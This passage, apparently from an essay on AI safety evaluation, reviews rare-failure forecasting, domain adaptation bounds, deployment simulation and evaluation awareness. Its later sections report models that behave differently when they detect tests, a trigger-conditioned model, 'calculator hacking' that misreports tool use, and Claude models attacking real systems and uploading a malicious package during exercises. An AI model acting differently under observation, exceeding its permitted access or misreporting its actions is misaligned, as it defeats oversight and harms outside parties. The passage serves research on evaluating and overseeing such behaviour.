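*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to forecast failures. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 10⁻⁸ chance of getting harmful output, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved while the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a 1% chance, the one in 100,000 has a 10% chance, and the one in a million has a 32% chance. A tester who had run only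 the first thousand queries would probably have seen no harmful output.

The pattern comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from much shorter records. The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks as a fixed power of n, where Q(n) is the chance for the riskiest of n queries. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten highest chances in the test set and extend it to larger n.

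The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few.

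In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 different sets of background instructions. They used test sets in which the model never picked the misaligned answer to predict how often the instructions would lead it to do so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

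This improves on 3/n, but it depends on two more assumptions. The chances must be measurable, and the riskiest queries in the test set must already follow the pattern that holds for riskier queries outside it. As with any sampling bound, the tests and real use must also share a distribution. The assumption about the pattern looks doubtful for our coding agent, because a task with a Windows junction in the folder differs in kind from an ordinary task. If one task in 50,000 has a junction, there is a 94% chance that 3,000 tests include none, and we can't predict from the ten riskiest ordinary tasks what would happen on a task with one.

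Nazeri and colleagues object that forecasts like these come with no guarantee. Their own method guarantees a lower bound, but only on the probability that a model answers one particular prompt harmfully. A model writes a reply one token at a time, so its possible replies form a tree, and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. If a search finds some harmful replies, the true probability of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities. The search uses patterns in the model's internal activity to decide which branches to explore. If those patterns lead to the wrong branches, the bound is weaker but still valid.

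In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9% for the probability of a harmful response. The search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million. The upper limit from sampling is still about 80,000 times the lower limit from the search.

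The method can prove that a model sometimes misbehaves, and it gives developers examples to use in further training. But a safety certificate needs an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, and Nazeri and colleagues still get theirs by counting failures. The lower limits also depend on how harm is defined. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even if the rest of it was a warning.

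### Severity

RAND separated driving outcomes by severity. For every 100 million miles, American drivers have about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths. Showing that driverless cars do no worse takes about 1.6 million miles without a crash, 3.9 million without an injury and 275 million without a death. Deaths are the most severe outcome but also the rarest, so they require the most test miles.

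We could instead measure the cost of each of the coding agent's failures and put a limit on the average cost per task. Suppose a deletion can cost up to $100 million. After 3,000 clean tests, the agent might still fail on 0.1% of tasks, and each failure might cost the full $100 million. The tests therefore only limit the average cost to $100,000 per task. If there is no maximum cost, no number of clean tests limits the average, because a failure too rare to appear in the tests could still cost enough to account for most of it.

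In practice, developers usually have some idea of the worst case and can reduce it. Backups and restricted access limit the damage one deletion can do without requiring further tests of the agent.

### Failures that happen together

An average of one failure in a million tasks might mean about one deletion every day, or no deletions for 2,700 years and then a million in a single day. Failures could cluster like this because every copy of the agent has the same weights. If an operating system update changes how folders work, all the copies could start making the same mistake within hours.

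Running more tests in the same week does not protect against this. If the testers draw all 3,000 tasks from one week, they have observed that week's conditions only once. To apply the 3/n rule to shared conditions, we have to count independent periods instead of tasks. For example, testers need about 300 days without a widespread failure to be 95% confident that such failures occur on fewer than one day in a hundred, even if they run a million tasks each day. This assumes the days are independent.

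The traditional defence against the failure of a single component is redundancy. Butler and Finelli give an example of three versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. The system takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, this happens on about 3 inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

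To test whether versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written from the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers sometimes make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, which applies even if the teams share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

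A second copy of the coding agent therefore provides only weak redundancy when it checks the first one's commands, because both copies miss the same errors. A model from another company might do better, but it was probably trained on much of the same text and will have difficulty with many of the same tasks. A simple filter on delete commands is more independent of the agent than either model, although the programmer who wrote it might also have forgotten about junctions.

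## Domain adaptation theory and the move from testing to use

All the limits in the previous section assume that users' tasks come from the same distribution as the tests. In practice there is always some distribution shift. Domain adaptation theory, the branch of learning theory that studies such shifts, bounds how much risk a shift can add and identifies the assumptions under which the increase stays small.

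### Adding the size of the shift

Suppose the agent stays fixed and the same loss scores it in testing and in use. We can measure the shift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Then

R(use) ≤ R(tests) + total variation distance

For a 0-or-1 loss, the proof takes one line. "The agent deletes files without permission" is an event, so its probability in use can exceed its probability in tests by at most the distance between the two distributions.

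Suppose the agent's clean record supports a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but 2% of real tasks are of a kind that nobody tested. If the other 98% match the tests, the distance is 2% and the bound rises to 2.1%. At a million tasks a day, that allows up to 21,000 unauthorised deletions a day instead of 1,000. The agent would cause that many only if it failed on every task of the new kind. It might fail on none of them, but the tests contain no evidence either way. More tests would shrink only the 0.1%, so even after 3 million clean tests the bound would still be just over 2%.

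A guarantee of one failure in a million would therefore require a distance below one in a million. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If there were a trillion possible tasks, half appearing only in testing and half only in use, the distance would be 1, and a sample of 3,000 tasks from each side would have no tasks in common. If both samples came from the full trillion, the distance would be 0, but they would still almost certainly have no tasks in common.

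The bound also assumes that testers and users apply the same standard. If, on 0.5% of tasks, users would object to a result that testers would accept, we have to add another 0.5 percentage points to the bound. Ben-David and colleagues include a term of this kind in their first theorem and expect it to be small in practice.

### The bound with three terms

Total variation distance counts every difference between two distributions, including those that make no difference to the model. Ben-David and colleagues replaced it with a distance that depends on the class of models in question. In their setting, a learner has labelled examples from a source domain and wants to do well in a target domain where it has few labels or none. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the email of existing users and now has to work for a new one. For every classifier h in a class H,

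R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The first term is the classifier's error in the source domain. The second is half the divergence between the domains, measured using classifiers in the class H. For any two classifiers in H, the set of inputs on which they disagree has a probability in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two probabilities across all pairs of classifiers in H.

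For example, suppose H contains the rules that classify oatmeal as hot above a certain temperature. The rules with thresholds of 40° and 50° classify bowls between those temperatures differently. If 10% of bowls fall in that range in winter and 30% in summer, the term is at least 20 percentage points. A new brand of oats adds nothing to the term if the temperatures stay the same, although it could raise the total variation distance to 1.

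The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier can achieve. For spam, it is small if the new user and the existing users mostly agree about what spam is. If a filter's source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5%, and λ is 1%, the filter's error for the new user is at most 8%.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h\*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds the rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and the errors of h\* in both domains.

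Estimating the three terms takes different data:

| Term | What someone needs to estimate it | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Scored tests | Yes |
| Half the divergence | Tests and real tasks, unscored | Only from users of an earlier version |
| λ | Tests and real tasks, both scored | Only from users of an earlier version, with scoring |

Estimating the divergence doesn't require labels because it depends only on the inputs. One can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. The estimate's margin of error depends on the VC dimension of H. At 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives a margin for the temperature rules of about 19 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each domain and 2.3 points with a million. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the margin falls below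 100 points only at about 670 million inputs from each domain.

A richer class of models, such as the one a large neural network can represent, is more likely to contain a model that does well in both domains, which lowers λ. But it also contains more pairs of models that disagree much more often in one domain than in the other, which raises the divergence. If the class can represent every possible rule, the divergence term becomes the total variation distance again.

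Theorists are still improving the bound. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) showed that a different training objective removes the source error, leaving only λ and a version of the divergence. Stavropoulos notes, however, that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from the target domain.

### Why unchanged labelling is not enough

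Under the *covariate shift* assumption, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but each input has the same label in both domains. People often hope that a shift of this kind does little harm. The assumption seems reasonable for the coding agent, since wiping a customer's database is a failure both before and after release.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two conditions, a small divergence or a small λ. Even if the labelling is unchanged and λ is as small as we like, for every learner there is a task on which it has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the target inputs wrong. The same holds if the labelling is unchanged and the divergence is small but λ is not. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorems cover any number of labelled source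 examples and unlabelled target examples.

The oatmeal rules show how λ can be small while the divergence is large. Suppose every bowl in training is at 20° and every bowl in use is at 60°. Thresholds of 40° and 80° both fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about every bowl in use. The correct threshold makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. The learner can see that the new bowls are at 60° but can't tell whether 60° counts as hot.

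*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) recounts an example of the opposite case, which we can also adapt to oatmeal. In training, the bowls have odd temperatures from 1° to 99° and none is tasty. In use, they have even temperatures from 2° to 100° and all are tasty. Any range of temperatures contains almost the same share of both sets, so the divergence measured with threshold rules is almost zero. A single rule, "even temperatures are tasty", labels both domains correctly, so covariate shift holds. But a learner that fits a threshold to the training data will predict that no bowl is tasty and be wrong about every bowl in use.

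Goodman's emeralds also satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because if the date of examination is part of the input, "green before t and blue afterwards" is a single rule that never changes. Assuming that the labelling rule stays the same therefore excludes very little unless we also assume something about which rules are plausible.

The same paper undermines the popular fix of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target. Redko and colleagues describe two tasks in which the learner receives the same data. With enough data, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

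Reweighting a finished agent's test results is safer. If Windows tasks make up 10% of the tests but 40% of real use, testers can make the Windows results count for 40% of the overall score, provided the tested Windows tasks resemble those in use. They can't do this for the untested 2%, since there are no results to reweight.

These theorems apply only if nobody has labels from the target domain. If a developer runs the agent on real tasks and someone scores the results, the sampling bounds from the previous section apply directly, without domain adaptation. For a fixed agent, then, the difficulty is obtaining real tasks before release and scoring the results.

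### When one label is worth more than a trillion examples

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a case that looks about as easy as possible. The labelling is the same in both domains, and every target input is at least half as common in the source domain as in the target. The class H contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", and one of them is perfect in the target domain. A single labelled target example would show which one.

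Without that label, the learner may need an enormous amount of data. If there are N possible inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ from fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples, counting both domains. With ε and δ at 5% and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 900,000 examples. With inputs of 300 bits, it is about 10⁴⁵.

To see why, suppose half the inputs in the source domain are labelled "yes" and half "no", with no pattern, and the target domain consists of only one of these halves. The learner has to work out which half it is, but it has no evidence until an unlabelled target input matches a labelled source input. Such matches become likely only when the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of N.

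Real inputs usually have more pattern than this, and similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner show that this assumption helps, but that the number of examples needed can still grow exponentially with the number of features. They also show that nearly all of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards the labelled source examples in boxes where no target input has turned up, and fits a classifier to the rest. If the classes are well enough separated and the source domain covers the target well enough, the algorithm needs no more labels than ordinary learning does.

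### Algorithms that certify or refuse

The impossibility theorems require the learner to produce an answer for every shift. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop that requirement. Their learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from deployment, then either outputs a classifier or refuses. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

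- *Soundness*: if it outputs a classifier, the classifier's error in deployment is below the stated level.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs in training and deployment have the same distribution, it does not refuse.

Without the second condition, an algorithm that always refused would qualify. The guarantee holds without any assumption about deployment inputs, but the certified error must grow with λ if no single classifier fits both domains perfectly.

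One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. For oatmeal, these would include the share of bowls that are hot and the share that are both hot and smelly. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It computes the moments of the deployment data for all products of up to k features.
2. It refuses if any of them differs too much from the corresponding moment in training.
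3. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The true rule doesn't have to be a polynomial, but it has to lie between two polynomials that are close together on average. The number of moments to compare grows quickly with k, and is already about 4.6 million with 100 features and k = 4.

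A second method works for rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary through the centre of the data. The algorithm uses the training data to locate the boundary so precisely that only a thin wedge of inputs remains in doubt. It then counts the deployment inputs inside the wedge and refuses if there are too many. This is more useful than measuring the whole shift, because the deployment data can change in any way as long as few inputs land in the wedge.

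Klivans and colleagues covered flat boundaries, intersections of several of them, decision trees and small logical formulas, all for training inputs with a known and convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth S-shaped units, the running time grows only polynomially if the training data are well behaved. The method extends to deeper networks, but in general the exponent in the running time doubles with each added layer. Language models have dozens of layers, so producing these certificates for them is still far from feasible.

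Refusing a whole deployment is also excessive if only 2% of the tasks are new. An older approach lets the learner refuse individual inputs, provided it refuses few of those that resemble its training data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if we assume nothing about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for either kind of refusal can be converted into an efficient algorithm for the other. When the all-or-nothing learner refuses, it has detected a difference between training and deployment. One can apply it repeatedly to smaller regions to find those where nearly all the inputs are new, and refuse only the inputs in those regions.

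The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training data, certifying even a flat boundary is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. But the same paper shows that this obstacle disappears for flat boundaries if the learner can choose which inputs to have labeled. Testers of a coding agent can do something similar, since they can invent any task and see what the agent does.

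The completeness condition also has a practical weakness. It guarantees acceptance only if the two distributions are identical, which never quite happens, so a learner could satisfy it and still reject every real deployment. *Tolerant* versions must accept small shifts too. The error bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) includes twice the tolerated shift plus twice the permitted excess error. With a tolerated shift of 2% and a permitted excess error of 1%, the certified error is therefore 6%, even if a perfect classifier exists.

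### Replaying real conversations

All these algorithms need inputs from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release. The nearest substitute is what people asked the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tested how well this substitute works.

The forecast starts from a random sample of user messages to the current model, each kept with the conversation before it but without the reply or anything after. The new model writes its own reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that show it. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. Using one grader keeps the standard fixed,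 as the total variation bound requires, though any mistakes the grader makes will affect both measurements.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the forecasting software after the release. The paper reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 7 to 15.

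The method did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that previously caused trouble, got 7 of the 13 right (54%). The sample is small, and the comparison covers only disallowed content because the usual test doesn't measure the other behaviours. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

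The method's biggest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

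For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as the simplest forecast, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but they can identify them only after release.

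### Changed prompts and imperfect simulation

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model is really used. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate these two sources of error. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates. The messages were the ones GPT-5.4's users had sent, so any difference came from the simulation. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and simulation, so any difference between them came from the messages.

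Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran on different software from real users' conversations, and they say they have since fixed this.

That is far better than the total variation bound guarantees. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the new model misbehaves on every new kind of input. If 2% of messages had been of a new kind, a rate of 10 per 100,000 could have risen to about 2,000 per 100,000. Nothing close to that happened between one version of ChatGPT and the next for the behaviours that OpenAI measured.

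Older data gave worse forecasts. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. WildChat is still useful to outside auditors, who don't have access to OpenAI's records.

Replaying tasks is harder for a coding agent, because the result depends on the state of somebody's computer. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the computer, with access to a copy of the code, records of past commands and read-only connections to network services. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, a third model compared real sessions with simulated ones and had to pick the real one from each pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the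 50% expected from guessing.

This result is encouraging, but a simulation can look realistic and still leave out a detail that matters, such as Windows junctions. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a million tasks a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost five times daily.

### Medicines, roads and uses that did not exist before

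These theorems aren't specific to AI. If a drug trial enrols only adults under 65, its results don't by themselves set an upper limit on the risk to 80-year-olds, and enrolling more patients under 65 doesn't change that. The same is true of a self-driving car that has only driven in dry weather and then encounters snow. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan mention AI systems for detecting skin cancer and pneumonia that did worse outside their training conditions, often because of distribution shift.

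Doctors and engineers can handle a change of domain because they can usually learn about the target domain before they enter it. The 80-year-olds who might take a drug already exist, so researchers can count and examine them and enrol some in another trial. A self-driving car company can test its cars in a new city with a person behind the wheel before it carries passengers there. They can also stay out of the target domain, by approving a drug only for adults under 65 or keeping the cars off the road when it snows.

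AI developers can do the same as long as a new model does roughly the same work as the old one, and OpenAI's results suggest that recent conversations are then a good guide. But what people ask of a model depends on what it can do. If the old agent always failed at moving a company's database to a new server, few users would have kept asking it to, so the records would contain few such tasks. These tasks could quickly become common once a new agent can do them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

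This is a difference of degree. Doctors find new uses for approved drugs, and other drivers change their behaviour around self-driving cars. But a new drug is still used mostly for the condition it was tested on, whereas developers often release a general-purpose model because it can do things the last one couldn't. OpenAI's study covered four releases in about eight months, and any of them could have changed what people asked for.

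Refusal still lowers the bound here. Suppose a filter recognises 95% of the tasks in the untested 2% and passes them to people. The new tasks that still reach the agent would then make up only 0.1% of all tasks, and the bound would fall from 2.1% to about 0.2%. But people would have to handle 19,000 tasks a day, including the new uses they wanted the agent for. If the developer lets the agent attempt these tasks instead, the developer will get its first real sample of them from users.

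## When the model can tell a test from real use

The coding agent in the previous section might have done well on the 2% of tasks that its tests missed, because nothing made it more likely to fail on those tasks. But if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failures fall mostly on tasks that the tests lack, which is the worst case that the total variation bound has to allow for. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

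### Two agents with the same test record

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares two models that respond identically to every input except those with a certain feature, called a trigger. For the coding agent, the trigger might be a sign that the files belong to a real customer. One agent handles every task with the trigger safely, and the other deletes files on every such task. The trigger appears in a small share t of test tasks and a larger share u of real tasks.

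A tester draws n random tests, looks at the outputs, and estimates the failure rate in use. If L is the difference in average loss between the two agents on triggers, then for at least one of the agents the expected error of the estimate is at least

(u × L / 4) × (1 − t)ⁿ

Suppose there are 3,000 tests, triggers make up 0.001% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and L is 1. The expected error is then at least about 2.4 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses.

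The reason is that the 3,000 tests have a 97% chance of containing no trigger. In that case both agents produce the same record, so any method must give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0% and 10%, so an estimate that is right for one is ten points off for the other. An estimate of 5% has the smallest worst-case error, at five points for either agent. The 1/4 in Srivastava's formula is therefore cautious, and a slightly tighter argument raises the bound from 2.4 points to 4.9.

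The 3/n rule still holds, because it applies only to the distribution of the tests. The unsafe agent's failure rate on that distribution is 0.001%, so its certificate would be true even though the agent would delete files on 100,000 real tasks a day.

More tests help as long as t is above zero. About 300,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including a trigger, which is feasible for software. But if no test can contain the trigger, t is zero and more tests don't help.

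The theorem applies even to a model that knows nothing about tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow, and testers who think of snow can add it to the tests. Evaluation awareness is harder to address because the trigger is then whatever distinguishes real use from the tests, including details the testers haven't noticed.

Testers can also choose their tasks instead of drawing them at random, and adjust each choice to earlier results. Srivastava's bound for such testers is much weaker. It assumes that the triggers are a randomly chosen set of inputs, so any task a tester picks has the same small chance t of being one. Triggers are then no more common, on average, in real use than in tests. The bound becomes (t × L / 4) × (1 − nt), which in our example is only about 2.4 failures per million tasks. A bound this low barely limits what testers can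 achieve if they have a good idea of what to look for.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also models whose unsafe behaviour no efficient tester could find from their outputs alone. These are all worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### A theorem about unlimited repetition

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets sampling error aside and asks what testers could learn if they repeated the same tests as often as they liked. The theorem has three assumptions:

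- Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with testing.
- At least two of the models under consideration behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

The test results then have the same distribution for those two models, so the developer cannot tell from behavioural tests alone which one they have. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

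The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof hardly needs the second. The green and grue hypotheses about emeralds likewise agree on every stone examined so far. The signal correlated with testing matters because it offers a plausible way for two models to behave alike in tests but differently in real use. Santos-Grueiro draws more careful conclusions than Arvan. The theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and it does not show that misalignment is likely.

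A small simulation illustrates this. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe path, but in use they are missing half the time. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

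Santos-Grueiro also produced a language model with this property, a version of Llama-3.2-3B that answers with one of two harmless labels. On prompts it hadn't seen, it always gave one label when its instructions announced a test and the other when they announced real use. This proves that such models exist, but when the announcements were reworded without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases. It seems to have learned particular phrases rather than the general idea of a test.

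### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured that more general ability by showing 12 language models records of interactions and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than it gives a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

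The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. Stronger models have come out since, so current models would probably score higher.

The scores depend on which interactions the researchers chose. Of the 746 in their collection, 413 came from tests, including benchmarks that companies cite in recent safety reports, and 333 came from real use, mostly logs that users had made public. About 76% of the tests were chats, often short questions with short answers, compared with 56% of the real interactions. The rest were sessions in which a model worked as an agent. Someone who called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 without looking at the content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that public logs are unlikely to match any company's traffic.

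The wording of the question also mattered. For each model, they chose the combination of up to five questions, from a pool of 20, that worked best on a fifth of the records. This gives a better idea of what a model can do than one fixed set would, because questions that suited one model sometimes got near-random answers from another.

Li and colleagues also found that scores depended on which model had written the replies in the real interactions. Every model that judged the replies rated Claude's as more like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues devised a correction for this. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include that correction.

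### From recognition to total variation distance

Li and colleagues don't connect their scores to guarantees, but we can calculate what an AUROC implies about the total variation distance V between tests and real use.

Suppose a rule calls every interaction that scores above some cutoff a test. Let h be the share of tests that the rule correctly calls tests, and f the share of real interactions that it wrongly calls tests. Scoring above the cutoff is an event, so its probabilities in tests and in real use differ by at most V. Therefore h can't exceed either f + V or 1.

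The AUROC is the area under the curve that shows h for each value of f. Under those two limits, the largest possible area is a square with sides of length 1, minus a triangle in one corner whose two short sides have length 1 − V. Therefore

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − V)² / 2, which gives V ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.89 implies a distance of at least 0.53, and 0.76 implies at least 0.31.

If the coding agent's tests and real tasks were that far apart, a clean record supporting a failure rate of at most 0.1% in tests would guarantee, at best, a failure rate of no more than about 53% in use.

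The 0.53 is an estimate for Li and colleagues' benchmarks and public logs, and the 53% is a worst case. A developer's own tests could be much closer to its traffic, especially if it draws the tests from that traffic.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Li and colleagues question models directly to measure how well they can tell a test from real use. They treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. The result also doesn't show whether a model wonders about being tested without being asked, or whether it then changes its behaviour.

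Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they can tell a test from real use. They built a probe, a simple formula that computes one quantity from a network's internal activity, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then tested the probe on ordinary user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, it distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer of the network.

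The models rarely mentioned tests, however. Another language model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, and in each set at least 93.9% of the answers showed no sign that the model giving them thought it was being tested. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such remarks. The internal signal did have some influence, since artificially strengthening it in four of the models made remarks about testing more common, though only slightly in some.

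A model can remark that it is being tested without acting any differently. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signal for being in a test changed how models acted on safety-related tasks, so at least some models do act on what they recognise. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

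An agent that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in real use still couldn't rely on an AUROC of 0.89 to pass a long series of tests. Suppose it mistakes 1% of tests for real use and misbehaves in each of those. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests without misbehaving is about one in 12 trillion. Tests that a model often mistakes for real use are therefore valuable even if it recognises most of the others.

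### Models that took real systems for simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for part of a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident.

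In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment, which revises that explanation, concludes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

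In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% to be real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

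Anthropic then altered the evidence and reran the model from points in the record. Just before the model committed to the upload, signs that the internet was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead.

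The model's answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect.

The other incidents don't all fit the same explanation. An internal research model checked whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the error, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

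These cases make bad test results harder to interpret, as well as clean ones. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their failure rates in real use could be far lower.

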